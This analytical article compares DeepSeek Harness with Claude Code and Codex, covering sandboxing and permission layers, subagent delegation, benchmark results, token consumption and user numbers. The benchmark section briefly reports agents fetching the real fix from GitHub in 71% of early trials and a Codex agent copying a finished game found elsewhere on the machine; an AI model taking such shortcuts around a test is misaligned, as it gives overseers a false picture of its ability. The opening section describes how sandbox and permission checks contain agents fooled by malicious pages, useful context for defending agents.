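### Where the safety limits sit

An agent harness can restrict a model by checking each request before carrying it out or by having the operating system block certain actions. The operating system's limits still hold when a malicious web page has fooled the model or when the harness has approved something it shouldn't have. Checks inside the harness can make finer distinctions, such as telling a routine deletion from a suspicious one, which an operating system can't easily do.

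Codex and Claude Code both combine permission checks with sandboxing. Barbaste and colleagues give Codex as their fullest example of safety controls, with written policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. y-agent's *Safety & Sandboxing* describes Claude Code as having three tiers of permission checks, two machine-learning classifiers and an operating-system-level sandbox. Each layer is meant to catch what the previous one missed.

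Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with `sandbox.enabled`. Even then, according to Anthropic, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because the computer lacks a required component, Claude Code runs commands without it. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes the program exit instead. An organisation can impose both settings on all its developers. If the user keeps the defaults, Claude Code's safety depends mainly on its permission checks and classifiers.

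Like Codex, DeepSeek Harness relies on the operating system to restrict the agent, using Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and a restricted account token on Windows. The user picks a level of access from a menu. i-SCOOP counted four levels in August, while Fidanov found three in a September version: read-only, writing within the project folder, and full access. The middle level limits only what the agent can change, not what it can read. During Fidanov's trial, the agent began by opening a note outside the project folder without an approval prompt. DeepSeek also lists an experimental "Auto approval review" plugin, which seems to be its counterpart to the reviewer in Codex.

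The sandbox in DeepSeek Harness is a replaceable plugin, so two installations can look the same on screen but enforce different limits. A company that wants to know what its agents can access has to read the configuration on each machine.

### Subagents, including the rivals

All three products can divide a job among several agents. When the blogger behind DeepakNess asked DeepSeek Harness to audit a website's code, it split the work among six parallel subagents. One took the scripts, another took the data files, and a third went through all 161 blog posts. Claude Code can do this on a much larger scale. Varshisth says its workflows spread across hundreds of agents, and Barbaste and colleagues considered its way of dividing work the most elaborate of the eleven they compared.

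DeepSeek Harness is more unusual in which agents it can delegate work to. Fidanov counted six subagent providers in the code. One runs Claude Code, one runs Codex, and another can reach any agent that supports the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard that lets one program control an agent in another. The Claude Code and Codex providers are off until the user installs them. In August, i-SCOOP described them as using the copy of Claude Code or Codex already on the computer, but by September each provider came with its own copy.

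If a programmer runs the main agent on an inexpensive model but wants Claude's opinion on a difficult redesign, DeepSeek Harness can start Claude Code in a planning mode that does not let it carry anything out. Claude Code returns a written plan, and the main agent does the work. Claude Code receives the text of the task and the location of the project folder, but none of the earlier conversation. The main agent therefore has to include everything relevant in the task, and Claude Code has to read the files again, which uses more tokens. The third-party plugin *dsh-claude-code* reduces this problem by returning a session ID, so that a second request can continue from the first.

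DeepSeek wasn't the only developer to run its competitors' agents. Docker's *Coding Harnesses* documents the same arrangement for Claude Code, Codex and two other programs. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, another open-source harness, could use Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably. They also examined Omnigent, a program from the data company Databricks that coordinates eleven companies' harnesses and has no editing loop of its own.

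### On the user's computer or in the cloud

The clearest advantage of Claude Code and Codex is probably the range of places they run. In August, i-SCOOP found that Claude Code also ran in a phone app and in the messaging service Slack. It could work on GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and run in the background on Anthropic's servers. Codex offered similar options and could also run as part of GitHub Actions, which starts jobs automatically when someone changes a project.

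At launch, DeepSeek Harness had only a web page served from the user's machine, a command for single tasks and a Python library. DeepSeek had removed a terminal interface from the repository the week before, and according to Fidanov, outside developers supplied a replacement in less than a week. A desktop app followed in September and needs 64-bit Windows or a Mac with an Apple chip. By November, Amplifying listed desktop, web and command-line versions but no cloud service.

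This hardly matters for a short bug fix, but it matters more for a task that runs overnight, because an agent on a laptop presumably stops when the laptop sleeps. The weekly report in DeepSeek's example would have the same problem if the computer were off on Friday at 17:00. A user can install DeepSeek Harness on a rented server and open it from anywhere, but then has to maintain the server. Fidanov, though generally favourable, recommends a hosted agent to anyone who wants work to continue with the laptop closed.

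### How quickly the differences shrink

Some rows of the table will probably go out of date sooner than others. Barbaste and colleagues had already studied eight of their eleven harnesses in April, so they could compare the code of those eight across about ninety days. In that time, Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word and gained a tool to import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Nine of the eleven harnesses supported skills in the same file format, and eight supported MCP.

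DeepSeek Harness can run hooks written for Claude Code or Codex, although DeepSeek describes this as a compatibility feature and considers its own method better. It also reads `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, where many projects keep instructions for agents. Its code mode, in which the model writes scripts to call tools, resembles a feature that Barbaste and colleagues found in Codex.

Fidanov concludes that switching from Claude Code takes almost no effort. That may be right for a programmer who works on one computer with a few hooks and an instruction file. A team that relies on Claude Code in Slack or on agents running on Anthropic's servers would have to give those up or build substitutes, and a hosted service takes longer to build than file formats and hook names take to copy. Claude Code's source is also closed, and only Anthropic can decide to open it.

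### A rival, or a kit for building agents?

Reporters had good reasons to call the launch a direct challenge. OODA Loop presented DeepSeek Harness as an alternative to integrated coding tools such as Claude Code and as part of a wider effort to win developers. 第一财经 asked whether an open-source war was about to begin among AI coding tools in the headline of its article *DeepSeek Harness预览版来了 AI编程工具要打响开源之战？* (2026), carried by 东方财富网. i-SCOOP argued that DeepSeek wants to own the harness layer because customers can increasingly swap one model for another, while a harness is much harder to replace.

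The convergence between products weakens i-SCOOP's argument. If Codex can import a customer's Claude Code sessions and DeepSeek Harness can run the same customer's hooks, harnesses are also becoming easier to leave. This helps DeepSeek attract other companies' users, but it would also make it harder for DeepSeek to keep its own.

APPSO argued that DeepSeek Harness is closer to a runtime, a base on which other agents run, than to a "DeepSeek version of Codex". It granted that the software has everything one expects from an agent on a local computer, including projects, long tasks, web search and teams of agents. But it said that people can also recombine the software's parts and replay its sessions, and that users would assemble an agent for their own work instead of accepting a general-purpose one. As evidence, it cited the modes, the depth of the plugin system and the roughly 300 plugins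 that testers had written within days. DoNews's *DeepSeek正式开源Harness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on launch night, and Fidanov calls the software "less a product than a chassis".

Fidanov mainly argues that a program that can call Claude Code and Codex isn't competing with them for the same place on a programmer's computer. I-SCOOP's reading still holds, because the calls go through DeepSeek's program. Someone who used to open Claude Code every morning but now opens DeepSeek Harness and sends Claude two hard tasks a week has changed main tools. Anthropic still earns money from that person, but probably less.

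APPSO's description of the architecture is accurate, but it drew on a closed test and on documentation that DeepSeek wrote for developers. DeepSeek has since changed how it introduces the software. Its launch page in August was for harness developers, but the current product page opens with "Ready to use. Right now." and mentions everyday tasks first, then coding, and finally building your own harness.

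## Does it do the work as well as its rivals?

DeepSeek Harness seems to handle programming tasks about as well as Claude Code when both run the same model, though the evidence is limited. Anthropic's best models still beat DeepSeek's on harder tests, but that gap probably has little to do with the harness.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. In one set of tests, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 of 45 hard problems, and DeepSeek's harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21. Claude Code may be the better harness, or Opus may be the better model. To find out, researchers have to run the same model in several harnesses, and several models in the same harness, on the same tasks. They also need to repeat the runs, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

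### The same model in several harnesses

Liu and Han (2026) ran this kind of test in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which is the source of the two scores above. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source agent OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a bare harness whose only tool is a shell. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. An agent passes a task if its changes satisfy the project's tests. The 45 hardest tasks are those that annotators expected to take at least an hour. Liu and Han blocked internet access because, in early runs, agents had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

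As an extra check, they ran V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line harness. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each combination passed, with repeat runs separated by commas.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | DeepSeek's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | not run |

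V4-Flash passed 19 to 23 tasks in every harness it ran in, and Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38. Moving V4-Flash into Claude Code closes almost none of the 15-task gap, so nearly all of it must come from the difference between the models.

Rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On 445 other tasks from the same collection, V4.1-Flash did almost equally well in all three harnesses, and any real difference is probably no larger than 3.2 points.

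DeepSeek Harness ran only once, though, on 45 tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test this small would detect a 13-point difference about half the time, so DeepSeek Harness could be several points better or worse than Claude Code without this test showing it.

Some models do score worse in certain harnesses. One Qwen model lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue when an answer hit the length limit. V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

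Harnesses with similar totals can also succeed on different tasks. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a game-building benchmark, gave V4-Flash the same 47 tasks in Claude Code and Codex. The model completed 18 in each, but eight of those succeeded only in Claude Code and another eight only in Codex. Some of this difference is presumably luck, since results on some tasks also vary between runs of the same harness.

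DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), compares the model's performance in eight setups, three of them modes of DeepSeek Harness, using the same tasks and model settings. One test was DeepSWE, a set of difficult software-engineering problems. *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026) lists scores of 74.2 in mini-SWE-agent, 72.6 in DeepSeek Harness, 69.8 in Claude Code and 65.6 in Codex.

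In DeepSeek's own test, its harness scored higher than both rivals but lower than a program that gives the model little more than a shell. If these are single runs, the lead of about 3 points over Claude Code could easily be chance. The 7-point lead over Codex is less likely to be, but I would want someone other than DeepSeek to reproduce it.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 52,000 agent runs, also tested DeepSeek Harness. The study combined four models with four other harnesses but ran DeepSeek Harness only with V4-Pro, so the harness's effect can't be separated from the model's. Among the other four harnesses, the ranking changed with the model and the type of task.

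The harness may matter more outside programming. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 everyday digital jobs, such as looking things up, comparing options and building usable things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32.47% of them in Codex and 12.99% in Qwen Code. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of patent work, six models averaged 30.3 in Claude Code and 24.1 to 25.4 in three other harnesses. Composio's *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash* reports that V4-Flash completed 14 to 20 of 30 business workflows, depending on the harness. It completed 16 in both Claude Code and Codex.

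Liu and Han found no such effect on spreadsheet editing, where the three harnesses they tested scored within 2 points of each other. None of these comparisons of non-programming work included DeepSeek Harness. That gap matters because DeepSeek's product page now puts everyday tasks first.

### DeepSeek's published scores

DeepSeek used minimal mode, which provides a shell and file editor, for most of the coding scores it has published since the summer. The V4-Flash release notes, quoted by 华尔街见闻, mentioned minimal mode before the public could download the harness. The scores for V4-Pro followed in August. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, few companies publish the harness behind their benchmark results, and publishing it lets developers reproduce them.

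V4-Pro is now mostly of historical interest because DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would answer all V4-Pro requests with the newer V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. The table shows the figures DeepSeek reports for both models and two rivals, in percent or points.

| Test | Harness used for V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
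| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 61.5 | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| ProgramBench | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 15.5 | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (security) | Claude Code | 56.4 | 62.8 | none given | 74.3 |

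V4.1-Flash roughly ties with Opus 5 on DeepSWE and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of multistep jobs in a terminal. It trails by 10 to 21 points on the other three tests with an Opus score. Doets points out that DeepSeek doesn't say where the rivals' figures came from, so these rows compare whole systems, and the harness used with Claude is unknown.

The tie on DeepSWE doesn't hold on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks. With Claude Code as the harness for both models, V4.1-Flash passed 23 or 24 and Opus 5 passed 35 or 36. Reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek ran its tests at the maximum, while Liu and Han seem to have left DeepSeek's models at their default. But DeepSeek's report shows that raising the effort from 25 to 100 on its scale adds only about 8 points on DeepSWE, and the gap on the hard tasks is about 26 points.

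DeepSeek's table also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Doets reports that OpenAI gives Astra a score of 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 31.2 for V4.1-Flash.

The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in November by another model developer, compares newer rivals with the version of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek updated on October 17. On DeepSWE, the DeepSeek model scores 73.9, GPT-6 Astra 74.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 74.2. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are just as close. These two tests now barely separate strong models, but SWE-bench Pro still does. DeepSeek's model scores 61.8 on it and Opus 5.5 scores 89.9. The table doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from the two American companies, so their lead on hard tasks may be larger than these scores show.

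### What early users saw

DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro late on August 12, and users soon complained that it performed worse than its official scores. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱* reports that DeepSeek took down its announcement within a day, while the model stayed available. Developers noticed hurried repairs to the model's files on Hugging Face and suspected a mismatch between the weights and the software serving them. DeepSeek announced the model again the next evening, along with the harness.

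The first complaints therefore came before the public could use DeepSeek Harness. They concerned V4-Pro running in other software, and possibly a faulty launch.

Independent testers also got lower scores than the 87.9% DeepSeek reported for V4-Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* cites 78.7% from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which used a harness called Terminus 2, and 54.68% from Vals AI, which used its own. These gaps of 9 and 33 points may not be due to minimal mode alone, because the testers may have differed in other ways, such as time limits. Scores also depend on how well a tester connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

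Even if DeepSeek's official score is accurate, ordinary users may get different results. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro at maximum reasoning effort, but the API defaults to a lower level. It also used minimal mode, while the program defaults to standard mode, which has many more tools.

Journalists' hands-on tests were mostly favourable, but each was a single trial:

- APPSO had V4-Flash build a sand-sliding game in DeepSeek Harness, Codex and a third program, Reasonix. It liked the DeepSeek Harness version best. In one of the two Codex attempts, the agent found the finished DeepSeek Harness game on the same computer and used it as a reference. APPSO said that one case couldn't prove the harness better in general.
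- 机器之心 asked for an animation of a well-known scene about buying a melon. It preferred the result from V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness to one from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and gave the harness much of the credit. Both the model and the harness differed, so the trial can't support that.
- 钛媒体 found V4-Pro faster in DeepSeek Harness than it had been in Claude Code the day before. But the task, a 3D scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, came with three sentences of the novel on the first day and 1,817 words on the second. Within DeepSeek Harness, replacing a long list of requirements with a short goal turned a poor scene into a decent one.

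### Does improving a harness improve the work?

Developers constantly update harnesses, assuming the updates improve the agents. In July, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, using the open-source harness Qwen Code. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved showed no statistically significant improvement, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls as earlier ones.

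The average hides the fact that quality rose in some releases and fell in others. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks but use more tokens. Drops in quality most often followed changes to context management or to the code that communicates with the model. In every example of a drop that the researchers documented, the code had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the program works, not how well the agent does its job.

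The study covers only one harness, which isn't DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek Harness lets users replace both of the risky parts with plugins, so it makes sense to rerun a few familiar tasks with a new plugin before relying on it.

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from changing a harness. In the preprint, dated October 23, a modified DeepSeek Harness solved 85.71% of 98 HumanEval problems, against 71.43% for the original, while using 87.93% fewer tokens. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, had kept these problems out of development. They made the changes themselves, although the headline of EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Harness Raises Coding Test Success as Token Use Falls 87.93%* (2026) makes the result sound like an improvement to DeepSeek's product.

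Some of the model calls in the agent loop are avoidable. When the model writes a program, for instance, it already knows that it will want to run the tests. The modified harness has the model write down such actions in advance, each with its exact arguments and a condition for running it. After each tool result, the harness checks whether a saved action *d* is ready in the current state *s*:

ready(*d*, *s*) = (the preceding action is complete) × (the condition of *d* holds in *s*) × (the arguments of *d* are fixed)

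Each factor is 1 or 0. If the product is 1, the harness can run the action without calling the model. For example, if the program failed to build, the condition for running the tests is false, so the product is 0 and the model has to decide what to do. The method saves tokens only when the calls it avoids would have used more tokens than the extra planning.

Saved actions explain only part of the result. Across the 98 problems, calls to the model fell from 954 to 415, a drop of 539, but the harness skipped only 147 calls by running a saved action. The researchers had also changed how the harness manages context and how it finishes a task.

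A separate test isolated the effect of the saved actions on 257 problems from MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. The agent used 18.62% fewer tokens with the saved actions switched on than with them off, but it solved four fewer problems. Most of the 87.93% saving on HumanEval therefore probably came from the other changes.

The higher success rate is unlikely to be luck. The modified harness solved 22 problems that the original had failed and failed 8 that the original had solved, a split that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the original harness started from an unusually low score. Codex, apparently with the same model, solved 90.82% of the problems before any modification, and modifying it by the same method did not change its score.

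HumanEval dates from 2021, and each problem requires one short Python function. The answers may well be in the training data of today's models. The test can't show whether an agent can find a bug in a large project, but it can show whether a harness wastes tokens. The original DeepSeek Harness used an average of 96,280 tokens per problem. Of these, 92,450 were input, much of it presumably context that had already been sent.

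The weak baseline also depended on the model, which the preprint calls DeepSeek-flash in one place and Qwen in another. With MiMo-v2.6-pro instead, the unmodified DeepSeek Harness solved 96.94% of the HumanEval problems and Codex solved 93.88%. With the modifications, DeepSeek Harness solved only one more problem, bringing it to 97.96%, but still used 62% fewer tokens.

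## How many people use it, and is it drawing them from its rivals?

By DeepSeek's count, about 1.54 million people a day were using DeepSeek Harness in early November, nearly six times as many as five weeks earlier. OpenAI's agents have many more users. Most of DeepSeek's new users probably didn't come from Claude Code or Codex, although the evidence for that is indirect.

### Growth since the desktop app

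According to DeepSeek, DeepSeek Harness had 271,000 daily active users on September 30, 429,000 on October 7 and 1.54 million on November 4, a 5.7-fold rise in five weeks. The number grew by 58% in the first week and by an average of 38% a week after that.

Reports disagree about whether the last figure covers one day or a week. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* says each of the three figures covers the week ending on its date. 钛媒体 calls the September figure a seven-day average but says the November one is for a single day. All three dates are Wednesdays, which slightly favours Yicai Global's account because weekly figures would normally end on the same weekday. But DeepSeek could also have picked three single Wednesdays.

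The growth is large on either reading. People tend to use work software less at weekends, so a single Wednesday's figure would overstate average daily use. If weekend use were half the weekday level, a Wednesday figure of 1.54 million would mean a daily average of 1.32 million across the week, and use would have risen 4.9-fold.

Averaging also affects the starting point. Bloomberg describes 271,000 as the level right after the desktop release on September 29, but as a seven-day average it would cover September 24 to 30, and five of those days came before the release. It would therefore mostly reflect users of the earlier version, which ran in a browser and required Node.js. The next figure would cover October 1 to 7, China's National Day holiday, when many office workers are off, so some of the later growth may come from people returning to work.

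The desktop app is still the most likely cause of much of the rise, because it removed the installation step that kept non-programmers out. But 智东西 reported that DeepSeek was giving away tokens when the app came out, and DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on October 17. Both may also have contributed to the rise, and three figures aren't enough to separate the effects.

### Who DeepSeek counts

The user and token figures cover only people who use DeepSeek's official API, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). The 1.54 million daily users therefore exclude people who run DeepSeek Harness only with Claude, GPT, a model on their own computer, or a DeepSeek model hosted by another company, such as DeepInfra.

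The true number of users is therefore probably higher, but it's hard to say by how much. People who keep the default settings stay on the official API, and I-SCOOP's tester with several graphics processors is probably unusual.

The count could also be wrong in smaller ways. A team sharing one API key might appear as one user, and a person with two accounts as two. Someone with an automated weekly report might count as active without opening the program. DeepSeek's announcement, as DoNews reports it, doesn't explain what someone has to do to count as active. It also gives no retention figure, so some of the 1.54 million may have tried the app only once.

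One rough outside check comes from Amplifying, which tracks public downloads from the package manager npm. It recorded about 827,000 downloads of DeepSeek Harness in the week ending November 8, or 1.4% of the npm downloads for all the coding agents it follows. The project had 15.7% of those agents' GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that users add with one click, so it attracts more attention from programmers than its downloads would suggest.

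The npm figure shows that the program has a real audience, but not how large it is, because an automated system may download the same package hundreds of times, while a person may download it once and use it for months. The figure also leaves out the desktop installers, which most newcomers since September have presumably used.

### Sixty million tokens per person

DeepSeek said that its daily users use about 92 trillion tokens a day. With 1.54 million daily users, that is about 60 million tokens per person, as Zhang (2026) estimated in the Global Times article *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*.

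Nobody reads or types that much. Most of it is old context, which the harness resends at every step. If the first request has *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more, the second request has *c* + *d*, the third has *c* + 2*d*, and the *n*th has *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The total over *n* steps is:

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of tool calls and results. Because each request includes all the earlier text, 50 steps use 500,000 tokens for the starting text and 2.45 million for the accumulated calls and results, or 2.95 million in total. The last request is only 108,000 tokens long. About 20 tasks like this would use 60 million tokens.

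The formula counts the model's replies only when the harness sends them back to the model. Also counting each reply when the model writes it would add at most 100,000 tokens in this example, or about 3%.

Because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, one long task uses far more tokens than two short ones. A 100-step task with the same settings needs 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as the 50-step task. This is one reason to shorten the context during a long task. A 500-step task would need about 254 million tokens if the context kept growing and the model could accept that much text, but 29.5 million if the harness cut the context back to 10,000 tokens after every 50 steps.

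Subagents can also reduce the total. Five subagents taking ten steps each would together use 950,000 tokens, compared with 2.95 million for one agent taking all 50 steps. This optimistically assumes that no subagent has to read what another has already read.

Twenty tasks of 50 steps each come to 1,000 requests a day. At ten seconds per request, that is a little under three hours of agent work, which seems believable for someone who uses it throughout a working day but high for someone who wants a few charts. Usage therefore probably varies widely around the average. If a tenth of users accounted for four-fifths of the tokens, for example, the other users would average about 13 million each.

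OpenAI's data on Codex shows how a minority of users can generate large usage totals. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at once at some point each week. They also found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

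### Does the total include cached text?

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse text that a model has already processed, and DeepSeek charges less for this cached text. DeepSeek's announcement, as DoNews reports it, doesn't say whether the 92 trillion tokens include cached text.

DeepSeek's token count probably includes text repeated from earlier requests. In the 50-step example, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new, and the other 96% are repeats. If DeepSeek counted only new text, the average user would have to run about 555 such tasks a day to reach 60 million tokens. That would be nearly 28,000 requests, or one every three seconds around the clock. Caches sometimes miss, and real tasks differ from the example, but no reasonable change to the numbers would make this a normal day for 1.54 million people.

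凤凰网's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026) treats the figure of 92 trillion tokens as some of the first evidence that agents are raising demand for computing power to a new level. Agents surely need more computing power than chatbots do, but cached tokens take much less of it than new ones, so the demand on DeepSeek's machines is much smaller than it would be if all 92 trillion were new.

Tian Feng, president of the Fast Think Institute, told Global Times that the consumption per user is a sign of a shift from single questions and answers to long tasks that agents carry out on their own. He is probably right, since short chats could hardly produce 60 million tokens. But the figure is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents do, because Jiang and colleagues' modified version of DeepSeek Harness solved more problems with far fewer tokens. A similar improvement to the product would lower DeepSeek's token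 figure and leave its users better off.

DeepSeek's plans could raise token use without adding users. On October 31 the Harness team published an article about what it calls a "super-agent", which keeps its context between sessions and works on several complex tasks at once. According to Yicai Global, the article argues that people's attention limits how many tasks today's agents can handle. An agent that needed less attention could do more tasks for each person, and so use more tokens.

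### How the rivals count

These numbers are hard to compare with the rivals' because the companies count over different periods and include different products. The table gives the most useful public figures for 2026.

| Product | Users | Period | Date | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | 1.54 million | Day | November 4 | Users of DeepSeek's official API |
| Codex | More than 5 million | Week | June 2 | Codex users |
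| Codex and ChatGPT Work | More than 35 million | Week | September 29 | Users of either product |
| Claude Code | At least 2.4 million | Week | Early 2026 | Inferred from a comparison with Codex |
| Tencent WorkBuddy | 32.35 million | Month | September | QuestMobile's estimate |
| Baidu Dazi | 9.77 million | Month | September | QuestMobile's estimate |
| Alibaba Qwen Office | 7.91 million | Month | September | QuestMobile's estimate |
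| ByteDance Doubao Work | 2.05 million | Month | September | QuestMobile's estimate |

Codex began the year with about 600,000 weekly users, according to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). By June it had more than 5 million, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them were knowledge workers other than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

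In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks, and began to publish a single user figure for it and Codex combined. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported that this figure passed 10 million that month. It reached about 20 million in August and, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), more than 35 million by September 29.

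Some headlines credit Codex alone with about 20 million users, but that figure probably also includes users of OpenAI's work agent. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives Codex 20 million users in August, but also cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, that puts the coding and work agents together at about 20 million. The number of people using Codex alone has therefore been unclear since June.

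字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI in July for not saying what a user must do to count as active in the combined figure of 35 million. Codex and ChatGPT Work are both options inside ChatGPT, so a regular ChatGPT user who tries one of them once might qualify. The 35 million is only 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits as it passed its July milestones, and temporarily lifted the five-hour limit on several paid plans. Like DeepSeek's free tokens, these changes encouraged people to use the product more while the company was publishing its growth.

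Claude Code's user numbers are even less clear. 虎嗅 wrote in June that Codex had less than 25% as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter. Since Codex had at least 600,000, Claude Code must have had more than 2.4 million. That number has probably grown a lot since, given that 虎嗅 puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $2.5 billion in February and more than $14 billion in June.

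### Daily, weekly and monthly users

It's possible to put limits on DeepSeek's weekly figure. If a product has an average of *D* users a day, and each person who uses it that week does so on *a* days on average, the number of weekly users is:

*W* = 7*D*/*a*

If 1.54 million is the average number of daily users over a week, DeepSeek Harness would have about 2.2 million weekly users if each person used it on five days, or 5.4 million if each used it on two. The maximum is 10.8 million, if nobody used it on more than one day. Even that is less than a third of what OpenAI reported for its two agents five weeks earlier.

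DeepSeek Harness could still have about as many users as Codex or Claude Code alone. A weekly total of 5.4 million would be slightly more than Codex had in June. But Codex has almost certainly grown since then, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out people who use other models, so ranking the three would be guesswork.

The Chinese products in the table are competitors too, especially since DeepSeek Harness's desktop app began handling office work. Their figures come from QuestMobile, a research company that measures app use, and Zhang lists them in the Global Times article. The September figures don't include Harness, whose desktop app came out the day before the month ended.

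If each user opened DeepSeek Harness on five days in September, 271,000 users a day would mean about 1.6 million monthly users, somewhat fewer than Doubao Work. On the same assumption, November's level would mean about 9.2 million, close to what Baidu Dazi had in September. The estimate depends heavily on how many days a month each person uses the product, which DeepSeek hasn't published. At two days a month, the November figure would be 23 million. Tencent WorkBuddy probably remains well ahead.

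### What OpenRouter shows

Global Times also cites OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. From November 2 to 8, OpenRouter's customers used 210 trillion tokens, 8.25% more than the week before. The October 17 version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash ranked first with 27% of the total, or 56 trillion tokens, up from 33.6 trillion two weeks earlier.

In the same data, Chinese models processed 116.18 trillion tokens for the week, up 16.71%, and US models processed 13.98 trillion, down 32.4%. Chinese models had led for 28 weeks in a row. These figures could suggest that developers are leaving American models for Chinese ones.

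But the two countries' totals add up to only about 130 trillion tokens, leaving 80 trillion, or 38% of the total, assigned to neither. Models from other countries could hardly account for that many, so the country totals may cover only the most popular models. If so, an American model that dropped just below the cutoff would make the US total fall sharply even if few people had stopped using it. The Chinese lead still looks solid, because US models would have only about 94 trillion tokens even if all 80 trillion belonged to them.

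OpenRouter measures which models people use, not which harnesses. A developer could run V4.1-Flash inside Claude Code through OpenRouter and add to DeepSeek's total without installing DeepSeek Harness. Most people who use Claude Code with Claude, or Codex with GPT, connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, so OpenRouter never handles their requests.

OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the world's traffic. It processes 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day, while DeepSeek reports 92 trillion a day from DeepSeek Harness users on its own API. If the two companies count tokens in the same way, those users would account for about three times as many as everyone on OpenRouter.

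Tian told Global Times that the figures put the vitality of China's domestic AI applications in the "global first-tier". OpenRouter's data doesn't support the word "domestic", because it groups models by where their developers are based, and the customers could be anywhere. The data is better evidence that programmers outside China like cheap Chinese models, but they can use those models without choosing a Chinese harness.

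### Are people switching?

Asking new users which agent they used a month earlier would be the most direct way to tell whether they switched from a rival. DeepSeek's announcement doesn't include that data, so the evidence has to come from what happened to its rivals.

Claude Code's growth slowed this summer. TickerTrends, a company that tracks product data, estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for Codex. 虎嗅 suggests that Claude Code had already won most of the developers who were easy to convert. DeepSeek Harness can't have caused the slowdown, because DeepSeek released it three days after the period ended.

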